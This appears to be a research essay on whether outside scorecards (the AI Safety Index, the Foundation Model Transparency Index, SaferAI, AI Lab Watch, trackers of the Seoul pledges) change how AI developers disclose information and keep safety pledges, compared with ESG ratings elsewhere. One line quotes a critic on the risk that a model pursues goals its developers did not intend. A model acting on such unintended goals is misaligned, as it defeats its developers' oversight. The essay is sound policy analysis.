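- Overall score: 0.44 ÷ 6 = 0.07 points lower

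Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. A single drop from A to F within the domain would lower Anthropic's score by 0.07, to 2.59, and it would still rank first. It would take six such drops to put OpenAI ahead.

On the same assumption, military use makes up one fifty-fourth of the overall score, or just under 2 percent. The three whistleblowing indicators make up 12.5 percent, because they share a domain with only one other indicator. An indicator under Information Sharing for whether the company answered the institute's survey makes up 1.7 percent, almost as much as military use.

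Reviewers don't have to weight indicators equally. If all of them graded Current Harms on military use alone, a fall from A to F there would lower a company's overall score by 0.67 points, more than enough to change which company ranks first. But a company can't know how the reviewers will weigh its military work, and the 2026 results suggest that they mostly won't mention it. An executive who gave up one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts to improve the company's grade would be accepting a large, certain loss for a gain that might be a few hundredths of a point.

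Written criticism may matter more than the score here. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) centers on the contrast between Anthropic's first place and its reported link to the strike on the Minab school. That contrast is more embarrassing than a difference of 0.07 points. But the strike had been in the news since March, and the Index added no new facts about it.

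Other coverage emphasized different topics. Axios led with companies weakening their safety commitments. The Winter 2025 edition, which had no military indicator, drew headlines about the lack of plans for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) both focused on this gap. Someone who follows the Index through the press could easily miss that it covers military work.

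### Criticisms of the method

The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It left the protection of model weights out of the index because companies rarely publish anything about it.

These limits matter most for military use, much of which is secret. Unlike PAX's questionnaire, the institute's survey has no section on military use, though it has 16 questions on whistleblowing. A developer may not know what a military customer does with its model, as Amodei's answer shows, but it knows what its contracts permit, and the institute could ask about that. The institute does use investigative journalism, so some of the evidence in the Index is contested. Wang and colleagues' stricter rule on evidence would have excluded the reports about Minab.

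Another complaint is that grades depend on **reviewer discretion**, so readers can't recalculate them from the evidence sheets as they could with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A company that wants a better grade has to guess what the reviewers care about. The reviewers also disagree. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation. Wang and colleagues published how often their two scorers agreed, but readers can't calculate this for the Index because its reviewers' grades are confidential.

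Still, there is a good argument for letting reviewers use their judgement, which is probably worth having for military work because cases differ so much. A fixed checklist would give a watermarking tool the same weight as a part in a deadly strike, whereas a reviewer can decide that the strike matters more. But in 2026 the reviewers left little evidence of having used that judgement. Short written reasons on military use for all nine companies would fix most of this problem, even if the grades stayed confidential.

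The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, also campaigns on the issues it grades. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) presents the Index beside news of AI legislation and the results of a contest called "Keep the Future Human". One of the Index's indicators records whether companies endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but a company could reject that policy position and still be careful.

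In its defence, the institute leaves the grading to outsiders and publishes the evidence, so a company can point to any fact it thinks is wrong. The statement on superintelligence doesn't seem to have distorted the results much either, since Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement. But the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, and these choices affect the grades. The Index is best read as the judgement of people who worry a great deal about catastrophic risks from AI. This doesn't make it wrong, but someone mainly interested in weapons might have chosen quite different indicators.

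Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model. A company can hardly prevent this retraining once the model is on other people's computers.

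This indicator can't explain Mistral's position, though. With equal weights, an A instead of an F would raise Mistral's score by 0.07, to 0.40, which is still below DeepSeek's 0.47. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Releasing open models also doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response. However, all four developers of open models finished in the bottom five, so the method may put them at some disadvantage beyond this indicator.

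### Four editions

The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. The Winter 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and Summer 2026 added Mistral and the two indicators on harm. Anthropic came first with a C+ in each of the last three editions. *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports Anthropic's C+ from the earliest of these, Summer 2025, when OpenAI got a C.

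Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions of the Index, only Meta improved its score, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Scores should rise over time if the Index is leading companies to improve, but the recent decline is weak evidence about their conduct because the indicators changed slightly, the panel gained a member, and reviewers may expect more of companies as their models become more capable. Overall scores can also hide opposite changes in individual areas. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but its grade for Risk Assessment fell from B to C+ while its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

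It is more useful to look at particular things that the Index rewards and ask whether companies started doing them, and why.

### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who will investigate, and how the company will protect those who report from retaliation. Employees may be the first to learn of an alarming test result, so the Index uses three indicators for whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

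Bug reported that only OpenAI had published its policy at the time of the Summer 2025 edition. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey but kept the full documents internal. Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and xAI mention some protections without publishing a policy, and the institute found nothing public from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The Index can't have caused OpenAI's decision, because the file name of an early copy of the policy dates it to October 2024, a month before the Index's first edition. OpenAI was already under heavy pressure for other reasons. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.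 In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding a right to warn the public. The following month, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is a better example of the Index's possible influence. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports, and it forbids retaliation. The institute's list of duties under the law doesn't include publishing the policy, so Anthropic seems to have done more than the law required. But Anthropic has also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which gives publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of good practice. The code or the Index could have prompted Anthropic to publish,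 or it may have wanted to match OpenAI. Google also signed the code and was graded in the Index, but it kept its policy private.

The Index may have reduced the pressure on Google to publish its policy. The institute judged the quality of each policy by scoring it from 0 to 10 on 29 items and averaging the results. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. Google did almost as well as Anthropic without publishing its policy, because the institute counted what the company had disclosed in the survey. A separate indicator rewards publication, but reviewers can give it as little weight as they like.

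All four leading companies scored well on promises such as confidentiality and protection for people who report in good faith, but badly on checking whether those promises work. None got any points for measuring outcomes, having outsiders audit the system, or watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation. These steps cost more than writing a policy and could produce embarrassing results.

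A good policy also doesn't guarantee that a company will treat its critics well. Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade for this. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. The reviewers look at a company's record as well as its documents, which keeps the Index from rewarding a policy the company doesn't follow, but they have to guess in disputed cases like OpenAI's.

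### Safety frameworks and other recommendations

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute has told the other four to do the same. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, had already promised a framework when they signed voluntary commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

The Seoul commitments came six months before the first Index, so they more likely prompted the earliest frameworks than the Index did. The institute itself links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The Index may have influenced the frameworks' contents, since it grades them in detail using indicators from the non-profit SaferAI. But the reviewers still found that companies rarely define their danger thresholds in numbers, a weakness the institute also reported in earlier editions.

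Companies have done less on the more demanding items. No company ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that test whether an AI system makes people better at causing serious harm, for the models covered in 2026. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. The leading companies also weakened earlier pledges to pause development, and the institute has asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse that change.

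Meta is the most promising example of the Index influencing a company, since it is the only company whose score rose. In April 2026 it published a fuller safety framework and promised to release a specification of how its models should behave, something the Index grades. It is also drafting procedures for staff to report catastrophic risks. The timing is consistent with pressure from the Index, but the changes could also be due to a leadership reshuffle, after which the reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude, or to the new laws, which apply to Meta too. No company appears to have publicly credited the Index for a change.

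### What the survey drew out

The Index's most clearly traceable effect is disclosure through its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, called the participation of five companies a "win for transparency". A different set of five companies answered in 2026.

Some of the answers are more revealing than the ones PAX got in 2019. OpenAI gave two that a company trying only to look good would have left out. It said that outsiders finished their safety tests only after the company had begun using the model widely internally, and that no written policy requires it to notify an outside body if a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said that it pays its outside testers, and Meta explained who would receive reports about dangerous models under its new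 procedures.

Candid answers can also expose a company to criticism. The institute used OpenAI's answer about internal use as the basis for a recommendation to test models earlier. A company that skips the survey gets no credit for what it might have disclosed, but it also avoids giving its critics specific admissions.

In 2026 xAI did not submit a survey response, for the first time since the Index's first edition. Its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and the institute had to judge its whistleblowing policy from its answers from the previous year. The missing response can explain only part of the fall, because reviewers also objected to large gaps in xAI's safety testing and to the images made with Grok.

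The institute gives no reason for xAI's silence. SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026, so the people who used to answer may have left or had other priorities. xAI may also have decided that cooperating wasn't worth the trouble after getting a D in the previous edition. If so, the low grade reduced disclosure, which the institute wanted to increase.

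## Have AI developers disclosed more or kept more pledges because outsiders keep score?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a clearer test of whether grading gets companies to disclose more, because it grades only disclosure and has graded some companies three times. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched it, lists as one of its aims encouraging developers to share more about how they build and release their models.

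Other groups track whether developers keep their safety pledges. This is a harder test of outside pressure, because keeping a pledge can require far greater sacrifices than describing a model.

### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford and other universities check 100 yes-or-no indicators for each company's flagship model. In the 2025 edition, these fall into three groups:

- 34 on what goes into a model, such as training data, hired labour, computing power and energy
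- 30 on the model itself, such as its abilities, its risks and the measures that protect it from theft
- 36 on its use, such as who uses it, what the company forbids and how it enforces its rules

A company earns a point on the Transparency Index for publishing a fact, whatever the fact is. A developer that reports enormous energy use therefore scores higher than one that uses little and doesn't report it. The indicator closest to military work covers the developer's five largest government contracts for the model.

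### Why scores rose in 2024

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. The average score was 37 out of 100. For the second, in May 2024, they kept the same indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but asked companies to report on themselves. Fourteen of the 19 developers they approached agreed, and the average rose to 58.

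Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much of the 21-point rise in the average score came from information that companies had not made public before. The average developer supplied new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points. Without it the average would have been about 44, so it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. The rest could come from changes in which companies were scored, disclosures made between the two editions, or facts that the researchers had missed in 2023.

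This is unusually direct evidence that a scorecard changed what companies disclosed. The companies wrote the reports because the researchers asked for them, and the reports contained facts that outsiders had not seen. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that training its model had produced emissions equivalent to 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its score from 25 points to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. It also published its first model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, for Jurassic-2.

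Companies gave up little by disclosing some of the new information. Scores for disclosing how companies treat the workers who prepare training data rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because several companies said they used no outside workers. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data, which can expose a developer to copyright claims, fell from 20 to 7 percent. OpenAI gained one point, and its only new disclosure concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text that the company had withdrawn because it was inaccurate.

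It is less clear whether the companies were responding to their grades or to the request for a report. Six of the 14 developers had not been in the first edition, and they scored only one point less on average than the eight that had. If a poor grade in 2023 had pushed companies to disclose more, the eight should have been well ahead. The comparison is rough, though, because the newcomers had chosen to take part and may have wanted to avoid a poor first grade. Two companies from the first edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part in the second.

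Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked for this kind of information. Others said it was hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve a disclosure. An outside request with a deadline may help employees who already want to publish.

An earlier audit of face recognition, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a model, has a more convincing comparison group. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those found in the first three systems in 2017. The three companies in the first audit had changed their products, which Transparency Index scores cannot show.

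### What happened by 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell to 41 in the third edition. That is close to the 2023 average, but the two are hard to compare because the researchers had changed almost everything about the test. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some standards stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

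Fewer companies cooperated, too. Seven wrote their own reports, half as many as in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents they might have missed. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Four of the six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the Transparency Index. The 2024 leader, a group that included Hugging Face, had scored 85 but was no longer in the index.

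Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not graded | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not graded | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not graded | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, while the average for the whole list fell 17. The six companies with three scores averaged 36, then 54, then 43, so they ended higher than they started even though the last test was harder. Most of that gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started near the bottom. Meta and OpenAI, which started at the top of the six, ended with lower scores than they started with.

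Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training its models. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but Mistral did not release its 2025 flagship for download.

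Companies decide what to publish each time they release a model, so a disclosure prompted by a scorecard may not last. Their reasons for publishing less have also become stronger as the business has grown. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

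IBM, by contrast, got the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples the researchers had sent out, a clear case of reactivity. The answers still contain information that rivals withhold, such as the estimated $10 million cost of building its Granite 3 8B model. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers have more use than ordinary consumers for facts about training data and risks, because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model.

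Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That seems right, and it would mean that a scorecard can bring about a minimum level of disclosure but gives the largest developers little reason to disclose more.

Scoring also has an effect within each edition. After the researchers sent out provisional scores in 2025, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and gained almost ten points on average. Some of those points came from explaining what was already public, so the average gain overstates how much new information companies disclosed in response.

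### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, found an average of 53 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell the models.

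These scores can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future pledges require each company to report publicly, for example after six months, on what it has done and whether it changed its behaviour.

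Wan and colleagues report more disclosure about model weights than the earlier study found. Eight of their 13 companies disclosed how they protect the weights, and the researchers credit the Transparency Index with drawing out some of this information. But of the 11 companies that scored zero on protecting their weights in the earlier study, the 2025 Transparency Index covered only IBM and Meta, so most of the apparent improvement could come from looking at different companies. The security measures may not have changed either, since both studies relied on what companies disclosed.

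### The Seoul deadline

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the next set of pledges, which AI companies made in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the limits it had set. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, there were 16 original signatories and four more joined later.

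The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded companies on their pledge in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. On 19 February 2025 it announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. It also found that many companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

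The March 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (a draft). Nvidia later brought the total to 12. Several companies published in the week of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline drove them. Most of the frameworks were out before The Midas Project announced its findings, so its criticism can't have prompted those, although the companies may have expected somebody to check.

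The companies that were late are a better test of whether public criticism works, and the results were poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that six signatories had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

xAI did finish its framework, in August 2025, but the final version promised less than the draft. The draft had committed xAI to letting outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version did not. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify". xAI also removed the specific limits it had set for dangerous abilities. A month earlier it had released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills, and it had done so without a model card, despite having promised to share its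 test results. A tracker that checked only whether a final framework existed would have recorded all this as progress.

Too few people may also have read the companies' safety plans for the details to matter. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people paid "almost no attention" to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them. People mostly noticed whether a company had a plan at all. A company judged only on that has little reason to write a demanding plan.

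### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has rated the details of companies' safety frameworks in several rounds. In the first, in October 2024, it scored companies out of 5, and none scored above 4, the threshold for *strong* risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. By July 2025 it was using 65 criteria, each scored from 0 to 100 percent, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

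Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI give the fullest account of the method. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company finds risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces it, and assigns responsibility for these decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The researchers scored 12 frameworks on every criterion and published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement.

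The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They were low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. But a company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could do much better by adopting what others already do.

Five leading developers have scores from both July and December 2025:

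| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

None of them improved. Google DeepMind and xAI both rewrote their policies during the researchers' five months of work, a short time for such a change, and both weakened parts of them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the internal councils that would review safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". It also replaced a numerical example of dangerous progress, a doubling of the recent pace of AI research, with "substantially accelerating".

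In its first round, SaferAI gave credit for research papers and model cards as well as frameworks, so that round is not a fair baseline for any company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, but SaferAI's change of method could explain some of the drop.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may weaken a document while improving its practices, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Still, SaferAI had graded these companies and told them in detail how to gain points, and they weakened their frameworks anyway.

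SaferAI influenced G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, more directly by helping to write G42's framework. G42 came third, with 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to draft the document it was scoring, which is a conflict of interest. They also suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to promise a lot because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

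### AI Lab Watch

Companies can also quote whichever scorecard rates them higher, since two fair scorecards can rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded a broader range of AI developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because it graded only written frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments.

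Stein-Perlman also commented on changes as they happened in *AI Lab Watch*. In April 2025 he called OpenAI's rewritten safety framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In June 2025 he argued that companies' reports on their models' dangerous abilities mostly did not support the conclusions they drew. He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so companies no longer had a next grade from it to prepare for.

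### Promises to pause

Companies have retreated most clearly on promises to stop developing a model, while outsiders were scoring them. Such promises are the hardest to keep, because a company that stops loses time and money while its rivals continue.

Anthropic once committed to pausing unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. By May 2025, its policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was ahead, on the grounds that doing so would add only a little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. In an updated version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, and they contrast this with the unexplained revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI.

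Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company justify releasing a model by pointing out that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's limit applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the limit may not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards are in place.

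Competition is the common justification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, argued in 2025 that fixed limits could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards. The argument has some merit, because if one company pauses and four do not, the dangerous model may arrive only slightly later, and from a less careful developer. But each company now measures itself against the others, so if one lowers its standards, the rest can lower theirs without breaking any promise.

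The grades gave companies little reason to keep their pledges. SaferAI had finished its assessment before Anthropic removed its commitment, so the change did not affect Anthropic's score of 34 percent. In the next edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose. Reviewers may have had good reasons to prefer the new framework as a whole, but the scorecard did not hurt Anthropic's reputation when the company dropped its most demanding promise.

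Anthropic did slow down nine months after removing the commitment. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

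Amodei gave security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) as the reasons for the delay, not outside ratings. He also said that no incident had prompted it. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but the grades are still an unlikely cause because Anthropic already ranked first with both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index.

The episode also shows a limit of pledge trackers. A tracker that checked only current promises would have given Anthropic no credit for pausing, because the company was no longer bound by its promise to pause unilaterally. A year earlier, the same tracker would have given it full marks for that promise, even though Anthropic had never had to act on it.

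### Placing the changes on the four rungs

| Change | Rung | Part played by scorekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| New facts in the 2024 transparency reports | More disclosure | Large: companies wrote the reports for the Transparency Index |
| Higher scores for IBM and Writer in 2025 | More disclosure | Probably some, alongside demand from business customers |
| White House pledges, 53 percent kept on average | Mostly disclosure, with some policies and practices | Unknown: nobody measured the companies beforehand |
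| Twelve safety frameworks after Seoul | A new written policy | Small: the pledge and its deadline explain most of them better |
| G42's framework | A new written policy | Direct, but through SaferAI's help with drafting, not its grade |
| Weaker frameworks and pause pledges | A written policy reversed | Grades did not prevent it |
| Smaller gaps in face recognition | A changed practice | Probably large: systems new to the audit still had wide gaps |
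| Anthropic's training delay | A changed practice | No sign of any |

No company in the table reached the highest rung, which is giving up revenue because of a grade. Anthropic came closest by holding back new models, which may reduce its sales, but it has only postponed their release, and the decision has no known link to a scorecard.

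## How do companies in other industries respond to being rated?

Rating agencies have graded companies on pollution and social conduct since the early 1990s, mainly for investors who want to avoid the worst offenders. They cover thousands of companies, so researchers can compare rated companies with unrated ones, which is rarely possible with the few leading AI developers. American law requires many factories, mines and power plants to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release each year, so researchers can check whether pollution fell after a bad grade without relying on the grades.

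### Pollution after a bad grade

The ratings in Chatterji and Toffel's study came from KLD Research and Analytics, a pioneer of ratings for socially responsible investors. KLD extended its coverage to the 1,000 largest listed companies in 2001 and to about 2,000 smaller ones in 2003, choosing them by size rather than by how much they polluted.

Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor first ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. Most of the difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that still had cheap improvements to make. Some of these improvements are very cheap. One electrical equipment maker reduced its copper emissions by lowering the margin of error in cutting wire from 10 to 7 percent, and a chemicals company had supervisors check for leaks every four hours.

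*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) used the same expansion to test whether companies also respond to their competitors' ratings. It followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, comparing each with itself as KLD rated more of its competitors. Companies with poor ratings again cut emissions more than unrated ones, but so did companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings, and the two rated groups did not differ significantly. Embarrassment may therefore matter less than the first study suggests, since simply being rated may make managers pay attention to pollution.

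Rated companies also cut their emissions more when more of their competitors were rated, but this depended on the industry. The table shows the industries in which emissions fell significantly as the share of rated competitors rose.

| Company's own rating | Heavy regulation | Light regulation | Strong competition | Weak competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
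| None | Yes | No | No | No |

Poorly rated companies, the ones campaigners most want to change, responded to their competitors' ratings only under heavy regulation or strong competition. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings work better as a complement to law and competition than as a substitute for them. But in competitive industries, poorly rated companies with an average share of rated competitors increased their emissions relative to unrated companies, possibly because they put sales ahead of the environment.

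The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Emissions were about 6.6 percent lower for each extra percentage point of competitors with a rating. At that rate, ten extra points would halve emissions, which is hard to believe. The calculation uses logarithms, so a fall from 7,000 pounds to zero counts about 13 times as much as a fall from 7,000 to 3,500, and a few companies that stopped reporting releases could strongly affect the average. Sharkey and Bromley also could not assign ratings at random, so something else that affected whole industries may explain part of the pattern.

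Companies report their own emissions, so some could have falsified the figures instead of polluting less. If false reports explained the results, reported reductions should be smaller in states with more frequent inspections, where lying is riskier. Sharkey and Bromley found no such difference. The test is imperfect because it used 2009 inspection rates and the state of each company's headquarters, which may not be where its factories were. Still, the evidence favours a real fall in pollution, and few AI scorecards can be shown to have changed companies' practices in this way.

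### Ratings that moved investors

Later research is less encouraging. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) examined 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020. MSCI is one of the largest rating agencies, and these ratings combine environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues.

Two years after a downgrade, funds with an ESG objective held 13.1 percent less of a company's stock on average, and after an upgrade they held 17.1 percent more. Downgraded companies' shares also returned about 2.4 percent less than expected over a year. But Berg and colleagues found no significant change in how much the companies invested or in how they managed environmental and social issues. The companies changed only their governance, which they improved after a downgrade and tended to let slip after an upgrade. Governance may have been the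 exception because changing it costs less and causes less controversy.

The funds had little influence to begin with. In September 2020 they owned 0.03 percent of the average company, so cutting their holdings by 13.1 percent would mean selling about four of every 100,000 of the company's shares. A board would hardly notice that sale, although the fall in the share price should have been easier to see.

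These findings don't refute the pollution studies. Berg and colleagues measured how well MSCI thought companies managed environmental issues, not how much the companies polluted. They also studied changes to existing ratings, whereas Chatterji and Toffel studied first ratings, which are probably more surprising. If first ratings do have a stronger effect, another grade may not make much difference to the leading AI developers, which have already been rated.

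First ratings can also have unintended effects. In *The Dark Side of ESG Information*, Hong reports that smaller American companies reduced their investment when the agency Refinitiv began rating them. Hong attributes the cut to lower expected cash flows and finds no evidence that the companies shifted the money to environmental or social projects.

Praise can also backfire. The CLS Blue Sky Blog cites research by B. W. Lewis on companies that gave less to charity after receiving positive recognition. Together with the decline in governance after upgrades, this suggests that some companies feel free to make less effort once they are rated well.

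### What happens when silence costs points

In April 2020 Refinitiv, which publishes ESG ratings, began giving companies zero for any question on which they disclosed nothing. Previously it had given them half the maximum score. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, followed 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023 to see how they responded to the change. Publishers of AI scorecards must also decide how to score a question that a developer doesn't answer.

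The new method lowered the scores of 86 percent of companies, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100. The companies that lost the most then improved the most. Of those that lost more than ten points, 40 percent had published a sustainability report before the change, and over 80 percent had done so two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40 percent to 60 percent. These companies also became more likely to answer surveys from another agency, S&P Global, and their scores from that agency rose.

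Some of the companies had begun to disclose more before Refinitiv changed its method, so Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the change caused the improvement, although the effect looks strong. Companies with little reporting lost the most points, but they also had the most room to catch up, and investors or new laws might have pushed them to do so anyway.

The new method also raised some scores, and the companies that gained tended to have high carbon emissions. They already published a lot about their emissions, and Refinitiv now rewarded them more for doing so, so a higher score often did not mean less pollution. These companies later reduced their carbon intensity, the amount they emit relative to their size, but the results for absolute emissions were not statistically significant.

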